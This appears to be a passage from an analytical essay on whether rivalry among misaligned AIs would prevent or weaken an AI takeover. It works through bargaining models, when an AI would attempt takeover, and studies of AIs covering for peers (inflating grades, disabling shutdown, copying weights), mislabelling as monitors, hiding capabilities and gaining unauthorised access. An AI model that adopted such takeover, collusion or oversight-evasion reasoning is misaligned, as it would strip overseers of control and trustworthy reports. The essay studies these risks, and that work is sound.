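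Those conditions are demanding. A party can withhold its information but can't disclose anything false. The parties must choose binding commitments at the same time. They must also start with the same beliefs about how likely each kind of opponent is, and share a source of random numbers they all trust. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor current AI systems are transparent enough. They present the theorem as an ideal standard for bargaining without a trusted third party, not as a forecast.

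They also construct a program that comes close to this ideal. Like Oesterheld's, it avoids an endless chain of simulations by cooperating unconditionally with a small probability, which makes it slightly exploitable. If that probability is 1 percent, a cheat can gain at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game. That would hardly matter in most negotiations, but it could matter to two AIs dividing the entire future who expected to lose only 0.1 percent of it in a war. The AIs could lower the probability, but the simulations would then take longer.

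DiGiovanni and Clifton imagine a secure box that would keep secrets safe during the inspection. Inside it, copies of the AIs read each other's full code and report what the commitments require. The box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything that another party's program refused to disclose. The AIs wouldn't need a judge, but both would have to trust the box. If one AI were much better at breaking into computers, it might be the only one willing to use the box.

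Separately trained AIs might also be unable to read each other's commitments, which could be encoded somewhere in the billions of numbers that make up a neural network. DiGiovanni and Clifton think that making these commitments readable may require developers to coordinate deliberately. Similar training might make this easier, so the similarity between companies' models could help their AIs bargain with each other, as well as making them more likely to fail together.

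If B asks for a protected inspection of a secret that would change the bargain, A learns that there is something to look for. The hardest secret to handle would be a way to break the commitments. B would lose its advantage by revealing it, but if B kept it hidden, A would be relying on a promise that B could break.

### Factions, copies and self-modification

The conflict of interest in Powell's model of a state with two factions could also arise inside an AI made up of many agents. Suppose peace is worth 0.6 to the whole system and war is worth 0.5, and the part that controls the weapons would receive 30 percent of the value of peace but half the value of war. That part would get 0.18 from peace and 0.25 from war, so it would choose to fight even though the whole system would do better with peace. A rival negotiating with such an AI would need to know which part was in charge and whether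 that could change.

An AI could also be more united than any state. A government has to persuade thousands of officials and soldiers to carry out a treaty, and the next government may cancel it. A million copies of one AI might all carry out the same agreement because they have the same goals for the world.

Even selfish copies, like Carlsmith's clones of a psychopathic egoist, could cooperate. Tennenholtz's program is fragile between strangers but well suited to exact copies, because their texts are identical. Each clone could cooperate with any other clone running the same program and fight everyone else. They would still have to prove that nobody had altered them, and copies with different memories or further training might no longer match. Even so, a coalition of copies would face fewer obstacles than one of AIs from different companies.

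Self-modification can help an AI either keep or break a promise. An AI might rewrite itself so that it no longer wanted to betray its partner, whereas no head of government can rewrite a successor's motives. But if it can rewrite itself once, it can probably do so again after the partner has inspected it. To make the change permanent, it would have to give up some of its ability to edit itself, or run on hardware that its partner could monitor. Either would be a serious sacrifice for an AI competing to improve.

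Self-improvement could also shift power faster. A country usually needs years to build up an army, while an AI might become much stronger within days. Speed alone doesn't cause war, because AIs could renegotiate faster too, and Powell's rule depends on how much power shifts between one bargain and the next. Many small improvements would leave time for compensation at each step, but a single discovery that made B dominant overnight would not. A would have a reason to attack first if it expected B to make such a discovery.

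### Whether backups make war cheaper

An AI with copies stored in many places might survive a war that destroyed the computers it was running on. This would reduce its losses from fighting, which would make a peaceful deal harder to reach. In the basic bargaining example, A's losses from war were 0.1 and B's were 0.15, so both preferred any deal that gave A between 0.5 and 0.75 of the prize. If backups reduced those losses to 0.02 and 0.03, the range would shrink to between 0.58 and 0.63. If each side were too optimistic about winning, a gap of more than 5 percentage points between their estimates of A's chances would then rule out every deal, compared with 25 points before.

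Smaller power shifts also become dangerous when each side loses less by fighting. In the two-period example, each side lost 0.1 by fighting, and A attacked if its later chance of winning would fall below 0.4. With a loss of only 0.02 each, A would attack if that chance would fall below 0.56.

But backups could also make a surprise attack less decisive. When either side can strike first, a peaceful division exists only if the advantage of striking first is no larger than the two sides' combined losses from war. In the earlier example, striking first raised A's chance of winning by 0.4 and the combined losses were 0.25, so no division could keep the peace. If backups cut the advantage to 0.1 and left the losses unchanged, peace would be possible. If they also cut the losses to 0.05, peace would be impossible again because the advantage would exceed the losses.

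Backups might also make promises more credible. Unlike Fearon's gunslingers, an AI that survived a betrayal through a backup could retaliate later, so its partner would have more to fear from cheating. But a stored copy can't retaliate without a computer to run on, and a rival that captured the copy might learn all of the AI's secrets. Backups also don't protect the factories and power stations that the AIs may be fighting over.

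### Why capable AIs might still fight

Clifton divides costly conflicts between rational agents into three main types: private information problems, commitment problems, and miscoordination, in which peaceful outcomes are available but the parties fail to settle on the same one. Greater transparency should help with the first two, but Clifton gives several reasons why capable AIs might still fight.

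Early in the development of advanced AI, competition might keep AIs from making themselves trustworthy to one another. An AI might know how to build a more transparent successor but need months to do it. If its rivals spent those months getting stronger, it could fall too far behind to recover. Each AI might therefore delay, even if all of them would be safer if every AI built such a successor.

Early AIs might also become able to start destructive wars before they can inspect one another or design successors. They would then be little better than humans at solving these problems, and perhaps worse at foreseeing the conflicts they were getting into.

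Some limits on verification might never go away. How willing a complex AI is to fight could depend on so many details that the only way to find out would be to run computationally demanding simulations of what it would do in different situations. Even then, a rival might not be sure that the AI had disclosed the real information.

AIs that can make binding commitments could also make incompatible ones, as when two AIs each commit to demanding 60 percent of what they are dividing. Clifton suggests that AIs also commit to fallbacks, so that if their first commitments clash, they switch to a second way of bargaining, and if that fails, to a third. But they would have to include compatible fallbacks from the start, and an AI might leave them out, hoping that a rigid demand would make its rival give in.

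Partial progress could even make war more likely. An AI that can't bind itself to carry out a threat may not make one, because nobody would believe it. If it gains that ability, it might threaten ten rivals and expect all of them to give in. If one refuses, the AI has to start a war it would never have risked before. Perfect transparency might prevent this, but AIs would probably become more credible gradually.

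Finally, an AI might not mind conflict much. Clifton points out that training could favour spite if it selected the agents that did best relative to their opponents, because harming an opponent would improve an agent's ranking. Suppose that in the basic bargaining example, A and B each value a loss to the other half as much as an equal gain for themselves. The range of deals that both prefer to war would shrink from 0.25 to about 0.08. If each valued the other's losses as much as its own gains, there would be no deal that both preferred to war, so being able to make commitments would not help.

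### What language models do with promises

Researchers have begun to test how AI agents behave when they can make contracts or read each other's strategies. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, play four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off. They told each model to maximise its own points. When the models played a game only once, with nothing to help them cooperate, the newer ones almost always chose the selfish option.

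The researchers then added several ways to support cooperation. Under repetition, the same players met again and again. Under reputation, players changed partners but could see a new partner's past behaviour. A mediator, a third party whose plan was public, could act for any player who delegated to it. Contracts let players promise payments that depended on each player's actions. The table shows the average share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, and the share they achieved in a simulation in which more successful models gradually replaced less successful ones.

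| Support for cooperation | Share of the gain | Share after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | 23–32% | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The models mostly gave self-interested reasons for their choices, and selection for selfish success made them cooperate more when they had a mediator or a contract. The experimenters enforced the agreements in these games. Misaligned AIs may therefore be able to work together without goodwill if something enforces their agreements.

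The results are very different when nothing enforces the contract. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), models negotiated and carried out a catering contract over several weeks, with uncertain prices, spoiled food and lost deliveries. Depending on the model and setting, agents broke their agreements with cooperative partners in 16 to 90 percent of runs, even when the contract was easy to fulfil. Telling the agents not to cheat, or giving them incentives not to, reduced the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, but they also earned substantially less. The agents also had trouble writing good contracts. In one very uncertain setting, only three of nine pairs of models agreed on terms that would benefit both sides.

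This supports the expectation that AIs would betray one another, at least when they can rely only on each other's promises. But contracts written as code may change that. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested several types of contract, some in ordinary language and others compiled into code, in a game that combined bargaining with moving towards a goal. They found that contracts the agents negotiated themselves could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading.

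To use Tennenholtz's idea, AIs also have to understand each other's programs. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received their opponents' code but analysed it so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored it and played randomly. By 2025, language models were much better at this. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner 2025) tested models on 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, asking whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when comments and revealing program names were removed, and 84 percent of the time when every name was replaced with a meaningless string.

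That may not be good enough for a takeover. Suppose a deal is 0.1 better for A than war if B keeps its word, and 0.8 worse if B cheats. A should accept only if it is at least 89 percent sure that B will keep its word. If 88 percent of the programs that A judged trustworthy really were, A would do slightly better to fight. Newer models can probably read code more accurately, but a real opponent could write its program to mislead them.

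Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested deception by having copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other, with instructions to be cooperative, deceptive or simply selfish. The deceptive agents often tried to exploit their opponents but didn't do much better than them. The researchers then simulated a population in which successful types spread. In a game about collecting coins, the selfish type took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperators could last, but so could a population of deceivers. Being able to read each other's code therefore didn't determine which behaviour would win. The programs also relied less on reading code after the first round, when the models writing them could see how the opponent had behaved, but partners in a one-time plot would have no such history to use.

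Glass replaced programs with short descriptions in plain English. In each round, one player read the other player's strategy, then either split a sum of money equally or kept all of it. A language model determined what each strategy required. Nine strategies played every possible pairing, and the winner, which shared only with players who would share with it, scored 59.1 points. A strategy that always shared scored 48.1, and one that always took everything scored 40.4.

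When two such strategies meet, each depends on what the other will do, so it would be consistent for both to share or for both to take. The language model acting as referee chose sharing, and it also guaranteed that players did what their strategies required. Two AIs planning a takeover would have no referee to do either.

The evidence from these experiments is limited because the agents played for points in short games, mostly with goals the researchers had given them. Still, enforcement made a large difference. Language models often cheat when they can, but often cooperate for selfish reasons when a contract makes cheating unprofitable. A coalition would depend on whether AIs could create that enforcement for themselves.

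### Greater ability and the timing of a coalition

Intelligence doesn't ensure that two AIs can avoid war. If both understood that war wastes resources, they would look for a procedure that gave each of them more. They might simulate the war and accept the result, or merge into a single AI that served both sets of goals. But each AI would still have to decide what to reveal and which procedure to accept, and it may gain by making itself look more dangerous before the talks begin.

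*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that greater capability alone won't make AIs cooperate. Developers mostly train AIs on fixed data and test them on fixed tasks, but people and other AIs change their behaviour in response to what an AI does. In one hypothetical, competing AIs make false restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking. Each system does its job well, yet fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

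However, Trivedi and colleagues mean cooperation that benefits society, not cooperation within a small group of AIs. They cite pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high without communicating with one another. Those algorithms cooperated at their customers' expense. AIs might be bad at cooperating with the world in general but still cooperate with one another well enough to exclude humans.

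The obstacles to a coalition probably weaken at different times. AIs only somewhat more capable than today's would be in much the same position as the states in Fearon's model. They could make promises but would have trouble proving which program they were running or what they wanted. Expected betrayal is most likely to prevent a coalition at this stage, except perhaps among copies of a single model.

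Private information should become less of a problem once AIs can inspect one another safely. Commitment should become easier once they can verify each other's hardware or build a successor that reliably does what they agreed. Those abilities would also help with power shifts and hard-to-split prizes, which are dangerous mainly because nobody can enforce a promise. Incompatible commitments, spite, and secrets too complicated to verify could remain at any level of ability. These could still cause wars between very advanced AIs, but they don't give humans the same general reason to expect every plot to fail.

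The order in which AIs gain these abilities matters too. If they learn to attack effectively before they can make binding deals, they may fight one another early, with humans caught in the war. If they can make such deals while humans still control most of the world's resources, they will be able to join forces and will have much to gain from doing so.

In the earlier example, A refused to join the plot only because it couldn't rely on B's promise of an equal split. An AI that expected binding promises to become possible soon might therefore behave well and wait, unless it thought humans would replace it first.

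## Whether rivalry would give humans warnings and informers

An AI that expects humans to replace it soon can't wait for better ways to make deals. It may have to try for power while it is still weak, and people would probably see it fail. The best remaining case for the reassurance is that rivalry, even if it doesn't prevent takeover attempts, could make them early, visible and weak, and could give AIs a reason to inform on one another.

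### Acting before it is too late

Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of taking over now and would have a 30 percent chance in a year. Its developers replace their models often and its rivals are improving, so it thinks it has only a 20 percent chance of still being able to try by then. Waiting therefore gives it a 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent chance of taking over, which is less than the 10 percent it has today. The AI acts now, with a 90 percent chance of failing in view of humans. It would wait only if it thought it had better than a one in three chance of still being able to try in a year.

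An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum turns this idea into a simple model. An AI's chance of ending up in control is *P*/*N*, where *P* is its chance of defeating humanity and *N* is the number of equally strong AIs, including itself, that would then fight for control. Both numbers grow over time, so waiting improves the AI's chance only while *P* grows faster than *N*.

For example, *P* might start at 1 percent and double every year, while *N* starts at 1 and grows by half each year. The AI's overall chance then rises from 1 percent to about 7 percent in the seventh year, when *P* reaches 100 percent. After that, new rivals can only reduce it, so the AI attacks. If *P* instead grows by half each year while *N* doubles, the overall chance falls by a quarter every year, and the AI does best to attack immediately, whether it starts with a 1 percent chance or one in a million.

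The AIs most likely to attack early are therefore the ones that improve slowly, because they gain nothing by waiting. The essay predicts that in a world full of such AIs, there would be a continuous stream of doomed attempts. Even a fast-improving AI may prefer a quick plan to a reliable one. In the first example, a plan with a 50 percent chance of defeating humanity would be worth about 15 percent if ready in three years, more than twice as much as waiting for certainty. The first AI to move may also have overestimated its chances more than the others, so its attempt would be weaker than it expects.

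But in the model, every new version of an AI is an enemy of the last. In the essay's example, one version wants blue paperclips and the next wants red ones. If a company trains each version in much the same way as the one before, the successor's goals may be similar, and the older AI would lose less by being replaced. Suppose the AI in the opening example has an 80 percent chance of being replaced by a version with the same 30 percent chance of taking over, and it values that successor's victory half as much as its own. Waiting is now worth 0.3 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 18 percent, so it waits. It would wait even if it valued the successor's victory only a fifth as much as its own. Similar goals would therefore remove some of the early warnings and make a coalition easier.

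A coalition among AIs would remove other warnings. AIs that pooled their knowledge might make *P* grow faster than *N*, and then they could all wait until they were strong. The essay gives reasons to doubt that such a coalition would last, but those reasons are strongest while AIs can't make binding deals. Desperate early attempts are therefore also most likely during that period.

Good security can have a similar effect. If an AI can safely wait and expects humans to catch a weak attempt, it has a reason to hold back until it is stronger. People would then see fewer attempts, but each would be more dangerous. Most of the essay's argument is, by its own account, irrelevant if one AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful within months, before it has serious rivals.

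### AIs that won't build their successors

An AI could also resist being replaced by refusing to help build its successor. A misaligned AI that can't control a stronger successor is in much the same position as its own developers. According to a comment on LessWrong, the AIs in one tabletop exercise, a role-playing game about the future of AI, were all misaligned and declined to improve themselves rapidly because they didn't think they could control the resulting superintelligences. In what may have been another game, the American AI refused to work on more capable AIs until people it trusted were in charge, although it was willing to sabotage China's progress.

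These games show that the idea makes sense to people who have thought about AI risk, but they are very weak evidence about real AIs. People played the roles of the AIs, and they may have already known the argument about uncontrollable successors. A participant in a similar exercise called that exercise unrealistic because the AI had started with an optimistic mix of values.

Rivalry could also undermine this restraint. As another commenter pointed out, an AI might reason, as companies do today, that if it refuses to build a successor, a competitor's AI will build one anyway. Suppose an AI values its present position at 0.5, where full control of the future is worth 1, and thinks it has a 30 percent chance of controlling a successor. With no rivals, it refuses to build one. But if there is a 50 percent chance that a rival will build a superintelligence that leaves it with nothing, refusing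 is worth only 0.25, and it does better to build the successor. If a model refused, its company would also have a strong incentive to replace it with one more confident of controlling its successor.

An open refusal would at least be a clear warning. An AI could instead do the research badly and let people think it had reached the limit of its ability. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni models a related problem, in which humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If a highly capable AI loses less by hiding its ability than it expects to gain by continuing to run, and highly capable AIs are not too common, all of them hide their ability. This includes aligned AIs, so even if people discovered the deception, they couldn't infer that the AI was misaligned.

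### Whether AIs would inform on one another

An AI that wants human trust has reason to expose a rival's plot, since doing so would make it look loyal and remove a competitor. According to the forum essay, AIs would do this constantly, and if one came close to winning, all the others would have a reason to help humans stop it. But the AIs would still, according to the essay, resist any measure that threatened all of them, such as shutting down the electricity grid. Humans could therefore defeat the leading AI with the help of informers and still have no control over those informers.

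Researchers have tested whether AI agents report a colleague's cheating. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave teams of three agents coding tasks that they could not complete honestly, because one test contradicted the instructions. In some teams, a fourth agent, controlled by the researchers, announced in the team chat that it had cheated to pass the same kind of test and that everyone did it. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the fourth agent's cheating in 87 to 97 percent of their final reports to the user. The five other models did so in 0 to 20 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol had no chance to report the cheating, because it submitted its work without reading the message.

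The two Claude models were also the only ones that never cheated. The reports therefore came mostly from well-behaved agents, and none of the agents stood to gain by getting the other into trouble. Telling agents that a human auditor was reading the chat barely changed the reporting rate, which was 31 percent with the warning and 29 percent without. The experiment suggests that some honest AIs will inform without being asked, but it doesn't test whether a misaligned AI would inform to harm a rival.

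The confession also encouraged some agents to cheat, which suggests that an AI that learns of another's misconduct may copy it instead of reporting it. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78 percent of the time when the fourth agent said nothing and 98 percent of the time when that agent admitted cheating. The rate fell to 45 percent when the fourth agent said it had reported the problem honestly.

Other AIs may cover for the culprit. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, put eight models in situations where doing their job properly would lead to another AI being shut down or deleted. In some scenarios, a model had to grade the other AI's work, and a low grade meant shutdown. All eight models sometimes protected the other AI, though nobody had asked them to. Their methods included inflating its grades, disabling the shutdown mechanism and copying its weights to another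 server. They did this most for AIs that had cooperated with them before, but also for uncooperative ones.

A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the general pattern in five models, although some of the rates were very different. It also replaced the AI under review with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The four models tested this way protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI, so the behaviour doesn't seem to be a special loyalty among AIs, but a monitor that is reluctant to get other AIs shut down is still a poor informer.

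Monitors can also misreport because of how their reports will be used. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its instructions. In each of 18 transcripts, the AI had refused on ethical grounds, such as an objection to helping with mass surveillance. The judges learned that developers would use a truthful label to train future models not to refuse in this way. Five Claude models gave the wrong label 62 to 86 percent of the time. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the false label would discourage refusals, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74 to 3 percent.

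Four models from other companies gave the wrong label only 1 to 14 percent of the time, but the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to approve of. Stricter instructions and an option to decline each made wrong labels less common, but even with the option to decline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong label in 27 percent of cases. The judges were defending behaviour that many people would admire, but a misaligned monitor could use the same method to protect behaviour that nobody would want.

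Rivalry also gives AIs a reason to make false accusations. Suppose one AI in ten is plotting, and an informer reports 80 percent of the plotters but also 20 percent of the innocent AIs, because it wants them removed. Only about 31 percent of its reports would be true. Humans would need a way to check its reports, or they might shut down the aligned AIs they most need.

### When the monitors come from the same population

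Mohseni also models AIs monitoring one another over a longer period. An aligned variant leaves a share *x* of its resources to humans, while a misaligned one leaves them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability *q*, and it then loses a fraction *σ* of its resources. Variants that keep more resources become more common at the expense of the others.

An aligned variant keeps 1 − *x*, and a misaligned one keeps 1 − *σq* on average. Misaligned variants therefore spread if *σq* is less than *x*. If it is more, they die out, as long as the monitors remain reliable. But if the monitors come from the same population, some of them will be misaligned too, and the model assumes that these never catch anyone. When a share *z* of the population is misaligned, the chance of detection falls to *q*(1 − *z*), where *q* is now the initial detection rate. The two kinds of variant do equally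 well when

*z* = 1 − *x*/(*σq*).

This is a tipping point, below which misaligned variants die out and above which they take over. For example, if aligned AIs leave 10 percent to humans, the penalty is 50 percent and the initial detection rate is 80 percent, the tipping point is 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 75 percent. Aligned variants always keep 90 percent of their resources, while misaligned ones keep a larger share as their numbers grow.

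| Share of AIs that are misaligned | Chance of detection | Resources a misaligned AI keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 64% | Misaligned AIs decline |
| 50% | 40% | 80% | Misaligned AIs decline |
| 75% | 20% | 90% | No change |
| 90% | 8% | 96% | Misaligned AIs spread |

A tipping point of 75 percent leaves a lot of room for error, but other assumptions make it much lower. If the monitors initially caught only 25 percent of misaligned AIs, the tipping point would be 20 percent. If detection stayed at 80 percent but aligned AIs left humans 30 percent of their resources, it would be 25 percent, because giving up more would put aligned AIs at a greater disadvantage. If one flaw in training misaligned most of the AIs together, the population could start above the tipping point.

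However, the model may be too pessimistic about misaligned monitors, which might report one another if they really are rivals. In the main example, if misaligned monitors caught others more than a quarter as often as aligned monitors did, the tipping point would disappear, and misaligned variants would decline however common they were. This strongly supports the reassurance, since it requires only occasional betrayal, but it assumes that all the reports are true. If misaligned monitors were half as effective as aligned ones and nearly every AI were misaligned, misaligned AIs would keep about 80 percent of their resources and aligned ones 90 percent. The result would reverse if false accusations took more than another 10 percent from the aligned AIs.

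Mohseni recommends monitors from outside the population they monitor. An AI from another company may not be far enough outside if its developers used similar data and methods. To impose the penalty, a person or another AI must also receive the report, believe it, and be able to take resources away from the culprit.

### Noticing a warning and acting on it

It can take months to notice that an AI has done something wrong. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website on July 18, 2026. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Its instructions prohibited several kinds of action, such as creating accounts, but didn't mention submitting forms. Anthropic found the incident on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police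 on October 7. The police had treated the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators, but they called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

When Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests on July 23, it also found incidents dating back to April. In three cases, according to ABC News, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic stopped all such tests the same day, but it had taken months to detect the earliest incidents. The tests had run without the monitoring that Anthropic normally uses for models on general release.

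This is evidence about detection only. There is no sign that the model behind the false tip was seeking power or trying to hide what it had done, and people looking for signs of a takeover might have been more alert. But an AI trying to avoid notice would presumably be harder to catch. A takeover attempt that fails quietly may leave a record that nobody reads for months.

Even when people notice a warning, they still have to recognise what it means. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* argues that a useful warning must come early enough for people to respond, make a strong impression, and happen suddenly enough to stand out. A series of weak attempts might not stand out, because people could get used to them. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that people may now dismiss or reinterpret an event that would once have united a country, or lose sight of it among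 other news.

*Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that there have already been plenty of warning signs. In one example, a version of OpenAI's o1 tried to overwrite its successor's weights. This resembles what the early-attempt model predicts, yet companies have continued to build stronger AIs. The article compares the situation to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad without realising that mercury is the cause. According to the article, future warnings are unlikely to be clear, but they would be much more useful if people prepared for them now.

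An AI might arrange a warning for its own benefit. In one of the forum essay's scenarios, it tricks a competitor into launching an attack that kills hundreds or thousands of people before humans defeat the competitor. The public then demands limits on new AIs but keeps the ones that seem safe, including the AI behind the plot. Humans have noticed the warning, believed it and acted on it, but their response gives that AI fewer future rivals and more time to get stronger.

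The first takeover attempt might also succeed. Rivalry can make an AI act earlier without making its attempt weak. An AI with a 50 percent chance of success might also act immediately if it expected to be replaced soon, and in half of such cases humans would have no clear warning before the takeover.

As with the five factions that attacked in turn, a series of weak attempts is safer than one patient attempt only if people learn quickly. Suppose each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success. Suppose also that people notice 80 percent of the failures, take half of those seriously, and respond to half of the ones they take seriously well enough to prevent further attempts. Each attempt would then have a 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 18 percent chance of leading to an effective response. If the attempts continued with the same odds, the chance that one succeeded before people responded effectively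 would be 0.10/(0.10 + 0.18), or about 36 percent. That is higher than the 30 percent chance of success for a single AI that could wait a year. If people managed each of the three steps 90 percent of the time, the risk would fall to about 13 percent.

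## Whether humans could strike better deals than the AIs do

People could try to benefit from rivalry among AIs before any of them attempts a takeover, by offering one AI more for its help than the others can. This is an ambitious version of the fourth assumption behind the hope that disunity protects humans. It requires people to succeed at the kind of bargaining that proponents of this hope expect AIs to fail at.

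In the earlier example, two AIs' plot fell through because A couldn't rely on B's promise of an equal split. Suppose humans now offer A 30 percent of the world's resources to help them stop B. A has to consider whether humans will keep their word once B is gone, and humans have to consider whether A will still settle for 30 percent without a rival. Either side could also be hiding how strong it is. So the obstacles that blocked the deal between A and B can block this one too. Distrust among AIs gives humans an opportunity only if some AI trusts humans more than it trusts other AIs and humans can trust that AI in return.

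### Why humans and AIs may find it harder to agree

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that these obstacles may be unusually large between humans and AIs, for several reasons. Governments can judge a rival state by its army, its spending and its past wars. For an AI, they may have little more than test scores, and nobody knows how to convert those into a chance of winning a war. The weapons would also be unfamiliar, since a biological attack would not harm software. Developers also have little insight into how an AI reaches its goals, and its behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to what it does elsewhere.

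Uncertainty about who would win a conflict wouldn't by itself prevent a deal if both sides gave the same odds. But Goldstein expects humans and AIs to analyse evidence differently and so reach different estimates. Some leaders may also assume that AIs will always be docile, and so put the human chance of victory at 100 percent. The two sides could then demand more in total than there is to divide, as two over-optimistic AIs could.

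Shifts in power are another problem, because AI capabilities may improve in sudden jumps and because much of what humans and AIs would bargain over is itself a source of power. For example, whichever side gives way on whether the AI has an off-switch loses power to the other. A compromise that lets the AI improve itself a little also makes it a little more able to demand a better deal later.

Goldstein's third concern is a lack of focal points, which are options that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose them. Armies have kept some wars limited by stopping at a river or not using gas, often without a formal agreement. Goldstein models this choice as a game in which both sides get 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by holding back only if the other is more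 than 50 percent likely to do the same. Humans and AIs may struggle to reach that level of confidence in each other. An AI may have no civilians or cities to spare in exchange for human ones, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

Two AIs would have fewer of these difficulties with each other. Both run on chips and make decisions at similar speeds, and they could agree not to attack each other's data centres. Power might shift as sharply between them as between an AI and humans, but they could probably judge each other's strength and recognise the same limits more easily. Goldstein's analysis suggests AIs have the advantage in striking deals on those two points.

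Some of Goldstein's remedies could narrow the gap. People could measure AI capabilities better, limit how fast they grow, and give AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides had a border to respect. They could also build AIs with very different architectures, which might make it harder for the AIs to act together. A weaker side can sometimes hold off a stronger one that can't coordinate its attack. But Goldstein also suggests designing AIs to analyse information as humans do, so that the two sides agree more often about who would win. If every company did that, the AIs would also reason more like one another.

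### What an AI would pay for human help

How good a deal humans can get depends on their leverage, meaning what they can withhold from an AI or the losses they can impose on it if there is no deal. Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* calculates how much this leverage is worth.

Suppose an AI that does not care about people can produce 100 units of whatever it wants with human labour, institutions and infrastructure, and 90 units without them. Mohseni defines the AI's independence, θ, as its output without this help divided by its output with it, which here is 0.9. The AI would give humans at most 10 percent of the resources, because beyond that it would do better alone. If a second AI wants the same help, each can raise its bid to 10 percent, but neither gains by going higher. In general, competition raises the human share only up to 1 − θ.

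If people need 20 percent of resources to be as well off as they were before AI, they won't get that share however many AIs bid for their help. Competition can raise the price of that help, but it can't make AIs need it. American farmers kept competing with one another after tractors arrived, but as Mohseni notes, the country still lost most of its horses and mules.

Rivalry can make a large difference when AIs still depend heavily on people. At an independence of 0.5, a single AI with all the bargaining power might give people only the 5 percent needed to keep them working, while two competing AIs would give them 50 percent. The maximum offer, 1 − θ, does not depend on how powerful the AIs are. It would stay the same if an AI became ten times as productive both with and without human help. The share people need could fall, however, because AI might let them do more with the same resources.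 If they needed only 5 percent, an offer of 10 percent would leave them better off than before. But when independence reaches 1, an AI with no concern for humans has no reason to offer them anything.

Humans have more leverage if they can damage the AI when bargaining fails. Mohseni adds this damage to the limit, measuring it as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources and human help.

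| AI's independence (θ) | Most it would concede if humans can't damage it | Most it would concede if humans can destroy 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 65% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 25% |
| 1 | 0% | 15% |

With an independence of 0.9, the threat of damage would make a 20 percent share possible. But the damage people can threaten has to grow as the AI does. If people can destroy data centres worth 15 units, they threaten 15 percent of an AI's output when it could produce 100 units, but only 1.5 percent when it could produce 1,000.

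These limits assume that humans bargain as a single party. But an AI could play people off against one another, just as people hope to do with AIs. If ten countries can each supply the chips an AI needs, it can buy from the cheapest, so they undercut one another until the seller is barely better off than with no deal. Mohseni proves that this happens however badly the AI needs the chips. Humans therefore have leverage only if nobody can undercut the supplier, for example because a coalition of countries controls all the chip factories.

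Even then, most people might not benefit. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5 percent of the population controls what the AI depends on. This group stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence reaches about 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about humans at all. Everyone else is already worse off at an independence of 0.5, unless the AI gives human welfare a weight of at least 0.81 out of 1. The groups fare differently because Mohseni assumes that the wider population has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict.

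The model may understate how much humans could gain from rivalry between closely matched AIs. In the model, an AI without human help loses only what humans would have added to its own output. But if humans help its enemy instead, the AI also faces a stronger enemy. Suppose two evenly matched AIs fight for control of the world, and whichever has human help will win 60 percent of the time. An AI that promises humans a share *x* of the world can expect 0.6 × (1 − *x*) of it with their help and 0.4 without. It would therefore promise up to a third of the world, however little humans produce. If human help gave only a 51 percent chance of winning, the AI would promise at most about 4 percent.

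An AI that wins with human help would have to keep its promises after it no longer needs that help. Humans could ask to receive what they were promised in advance, but they would then have to defend it against an AI that had just beaten its only serious rival. A close contest can therefore lead AIs to promise humans a lot, but it doesn't make those promises credible.

### When people can move to a different AI

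In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, Henry Thompson is more optimistic about rivalry. Thompson imagines several AIs that each control their own area and are too strong for humans to punish. They want a material that people produce, such as zinc. If one AI takes too much, people can move part of their production to an area where another AI takes less.

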